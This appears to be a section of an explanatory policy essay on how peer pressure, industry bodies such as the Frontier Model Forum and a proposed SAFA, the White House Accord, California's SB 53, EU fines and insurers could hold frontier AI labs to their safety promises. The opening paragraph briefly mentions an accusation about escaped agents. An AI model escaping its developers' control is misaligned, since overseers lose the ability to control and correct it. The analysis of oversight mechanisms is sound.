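An accusation doesn't have to pass every test. Marks risked little, but anyone could see that the card was missing. Mistral's poor grade makes Mensch look hypocritical, but he could still be right about the escaped agents. Outsiders can't check an accusation about something hidden inside a lab, however, and rivals seldom have first-hand knowledge of it. In such cases, an employee who risks her job to reveal it is a better witness than any competitor.

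## What would give peer pressure more force?

A lab may lose nothing even when readers believe an accusation against it. Several arrangements could change that, but most of those that existed in December 2026 were voluntary.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum's *Membership* page lists three requirements for joining. A company must be able to build or deploy frontier models, have a record of commitment to safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work.

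In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to warn one another about dangers specific to frontier AI. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the agreement covers threats, worrying new capabilities, and flaws such as tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. But its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* calls the sharing voluntary, so a member that discovers such a trick and keeps quiet probably hasn't broken the agreement.

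The three tests are for admission, and the Forum doesn't advertise a procedure for expelling a member. Expulsion could also make the expelled lab's models more dangerous to everybody, because the lab would stop receiving warnings about attacks on models like its own. Members that jointly shut out a competitor might also face an antitrust suit. The threat of expulsion would not have applied to xAI, the target of the clearest complaints from rivals, because it was not a member when the others signed the agreement.

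### A self-regulator for frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a stronger body that would receive labs' new models 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown if it found a major danger (Semafor, *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight*, 2026). The labs would pay for it (The Next Web, *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*). Hassabis said the heads of the other major labs broadly agreed, and he hoped to have it running before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

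His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The firms pay for FINRA, but its power comes from the state. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, so a firm that FINRA expels has to stop doing so. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA. The nuclear industry's institute also had a regulator behind it. Without a similar law, a lab could go on selling its models after an AI body expelled it.

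Anthropic, Google and OpenAI initially wanted federal oversight. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the three labs were working on standards together, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By late September, they planned to launch a body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027. In early December, there was no sign that it had opened.

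SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would also work out how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made, according to 李's Chinese account of the plan, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. This could be its most useful job, since critics find it hard to enforce undefined promises. But the labs had not decided who would have to join or whether SAFA would run tests itself, and they expected its first evaluations to leave out Meta and many open-weight developers. Stan reports that its enforcement powers were also unsettled.

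Musk called for the leading American labs and "three or four" Chinese ones to test one another's models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests of each other's models, this would give rivals evidence before customers could use a model, although the developer could ignore the findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She thinks they also need, among other things, common ways of measuring risk and a duty on companies to fix the faults that testers find.

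### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that the companies promised to set up:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use;
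- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no dates until the White House published some on 3 December. They appear in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

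| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

A company that misses a deadline faces no set penalty. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The deadlines are also easy to meet. A company can hire an auditor by signing a contract, and Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline to finish. There is also no deadline for publishing results, so a company could meet them all without telling outsiders anything new about its models.

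The dates make it easier for rivals to use the promises to pressure each other. From 1 January, anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and any that can't will look worse than the others.

The government could also act against a company that falls short. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the officials running the administration's AI task force warned companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's vice chairs, also chairs the FTC. The day after the signing, Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reported that the FTC would investigate OpenAI and Anthropic.

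That investigation is about harm to consumers, and there is no sign that the FTC is using it to enforce the accord. But the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so its powers do more to keep labs honest about the accord than to make them carry it out. A lab that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned would risk a case, but one that missed the deadline and admitted it probably would not.

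### Law as a backstop

Under California's SB 53, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer skips a test that it promised in its published framework to run before every release. Rivals can't sue under the act, but they can report the violation to the attorney general.

SB 53 also makes it harder to avoid a report by not calling a model "frontier", as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *From Veto to Victory* by the law firm BCLP. California's technology department must review the definition every year, starting by January 2027. Outsiders still have to estimate how much computing a lab used, so they and the lab may disagree about whether a model qualifies.

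SB 53 lets a developer weaken its promises as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. xAI could therefore delete its numerical limits, and Anthropic could probably withdraw its promise to pause as lawfully today as it did in February. The law does require a lab to keep its promises until it changes them, and the published reasons give critics an explanation to attack.

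European penalties are much larger. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promises to write a safety framework and to send regulators a report on each of its riskiest models. Regulators can ask questions that rivals can't, but rivals see less of the answers than they would if the company published them in a system card.

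Reporting deadlines for safety incidents also differ. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, while California and the European code vary the deadline by severity. An incident report can reveal an internal failure that a lab's competitors would never have seen, though the state may keep the details confidential.

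In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would require frontier labs to bring in outside evaluators, and Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports it. Private verifiers would need a licence from the Commerce Department. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that competition would make these verifiers quick and competent, and that the threat of losing the licence would keep them rigorous. The argument depends mostly on that threat, because a lab choosing its own verifier may prefer a lenient one.

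The bill could also weaken the existing backstop of state law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, says it would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law. Supporters want one national standard instead of what one of them, quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office, calls "a fifty-state patchwork". But the version the post examined did not tie the override to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the duties but not the override, labs would have to follow neither those duties nor the overridden state rules.

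A federal duty also needs somebody to enforce it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, says that the new office would have no authorised budget, no special hiring powers and only 180 days to write its regulations. Both posts discuss early versions of the bill, and its sponsors could fix these problems fairly easily.

### Do voluntary schemes delay law?

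Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, dismissed the accord within a week of its signing. She called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and wanted Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The worry is that a company with a voluntary scheme can tell legislators it is already dealing with the problem.

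The administration has given this worry some support. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump said that AI companies should police themselves.

Defenders of voluntary schemes reply that these schemes give legislators something to write into law. SB 53 requires the kind of framework that labs had already been publishing for two years. Lawmakers drafting such a requirement in 2022 would have had no working examples. CSIS found that voluntary commitments and laws had converged on much the same practices, such as publishing a safety policy, looking for dangerous capabilities and reducing the risks. The White House Accord itself says that it may eventually make sense to turn its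 measures into law.

Both sides are partly right about the standards body. The federal plan stalled before the labs decided to go ahead without the government, so the voluntary scheme didn't cause the stall. But 李 reports that the White House told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved. Government action now depended on a voluntary agreement, which gave any company that wanted to delay the government a reason to delay the agreement.

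The reply is also weaker when AI is advancing quickly. About 27 months passed between Anthropic's first framework and the day SB 53 took effect. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, the length of the software tasks AI can complete would double seven times in that time. Legislators who waited for another voluntary practice to mature could be regulating systems very different from the ones that practice was designed for.

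### Buyers and insurers

A standards body can enforce its standards without a law if customers refuse to buy from labs it hasn't certified. There are few signs of customers doing this so far. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask suppliers of language models for basic documentation, including model or system cards. The instruction was meant to keep political bias out of government AI, but it shows how easily a large buyer can make a safety document a condition of sale. The government can also use its buying power against labs that show restraint, as it did when Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract.

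An insurer could charge a careless lab more, or refuse to cover it. Many AI insurers have instead tried to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI. A blanket exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike, so it gives neither a reason to improve.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, connects insurance to safety by testing AI agents against its own standard. This mostly concerns businesses that sell or use agents, and the tests look for faults that customers already dislike, such as leaked data and invented facts. There is little public evidence that any frontier lab pays a lower premium because it publishes system cards or delays dangerous models.

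Insurance also works badly for the largest harms. A lab might have $1 billion of cover and $50 billion of assets. If it caused $5 trillion of damage, the insurer would pay no more than it would for $1 billion of damage, and the lab couldn't pay for most of the rest, so neither has a financial reason to care about the full amount.

### A missing system card

Suppose a lab with annual revenue of $10 billion releases a frontier model in March 2027 without a system card. The lab belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, has signed the accord, and sells in California and Europe. Skipping the card lets it launch two weeks early, which is worth $100 million. These numbers are invented, but the penalties are those in force in December 2026.

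| Arrangement | Who would notice | Who could act | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Anyone, on the day of release | Rivals' researchers and the press | Embarrassment, and perhaps some recruits |
| Frontier Model Forum | Other members | Members, but none has to | Probably nothing |
| SAFA, if it has opened | Its staff, if the lab has joined | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House Accord | The lab's safety team and auditor | The lab's board | No set penalty, and the accord's four layers don't include publishing a card |
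| California law | State officials, or a rival who tells them | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU law | Regulators, if the lab hasn't sent them a report either | The European Commission | Up to $300 million |
| Customers | Buyers that ask for the card | Each buyer | Lost sales |
| Insurers | An underwriter that asks for the card | The insurer | A higher premium, in theory |

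The lab brings in $1 million about every 53 minutes. California might count two violations, one for the missing report and another if the lab's own framework had promised a card. Even then, the maximum penalty would be 2 percent of what the lab gained by not publishing. A determined attorney general could cause the lab more trouble through bad publicity than through the fine.

The maximum European fine is three times the lab's gain, so it would deter the lab if the chance of paying it in full were more than one in three. That chance is probably much lower for a first offence. The lab could also avoid the fine without publishing anything by sending regulators an adequate private report.

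If an official could keep the model off the market until the lab published the card, a large fine would be unnecessary, because the lab would lose its two-week head start and the whole $100 million that came with it. Congress could give an AI standards body that power. Rivals would still be useful to it, since their researchers would probably be among the first to notice that the card was missing, and telling an official would be easier for them than starting a public quarrel.
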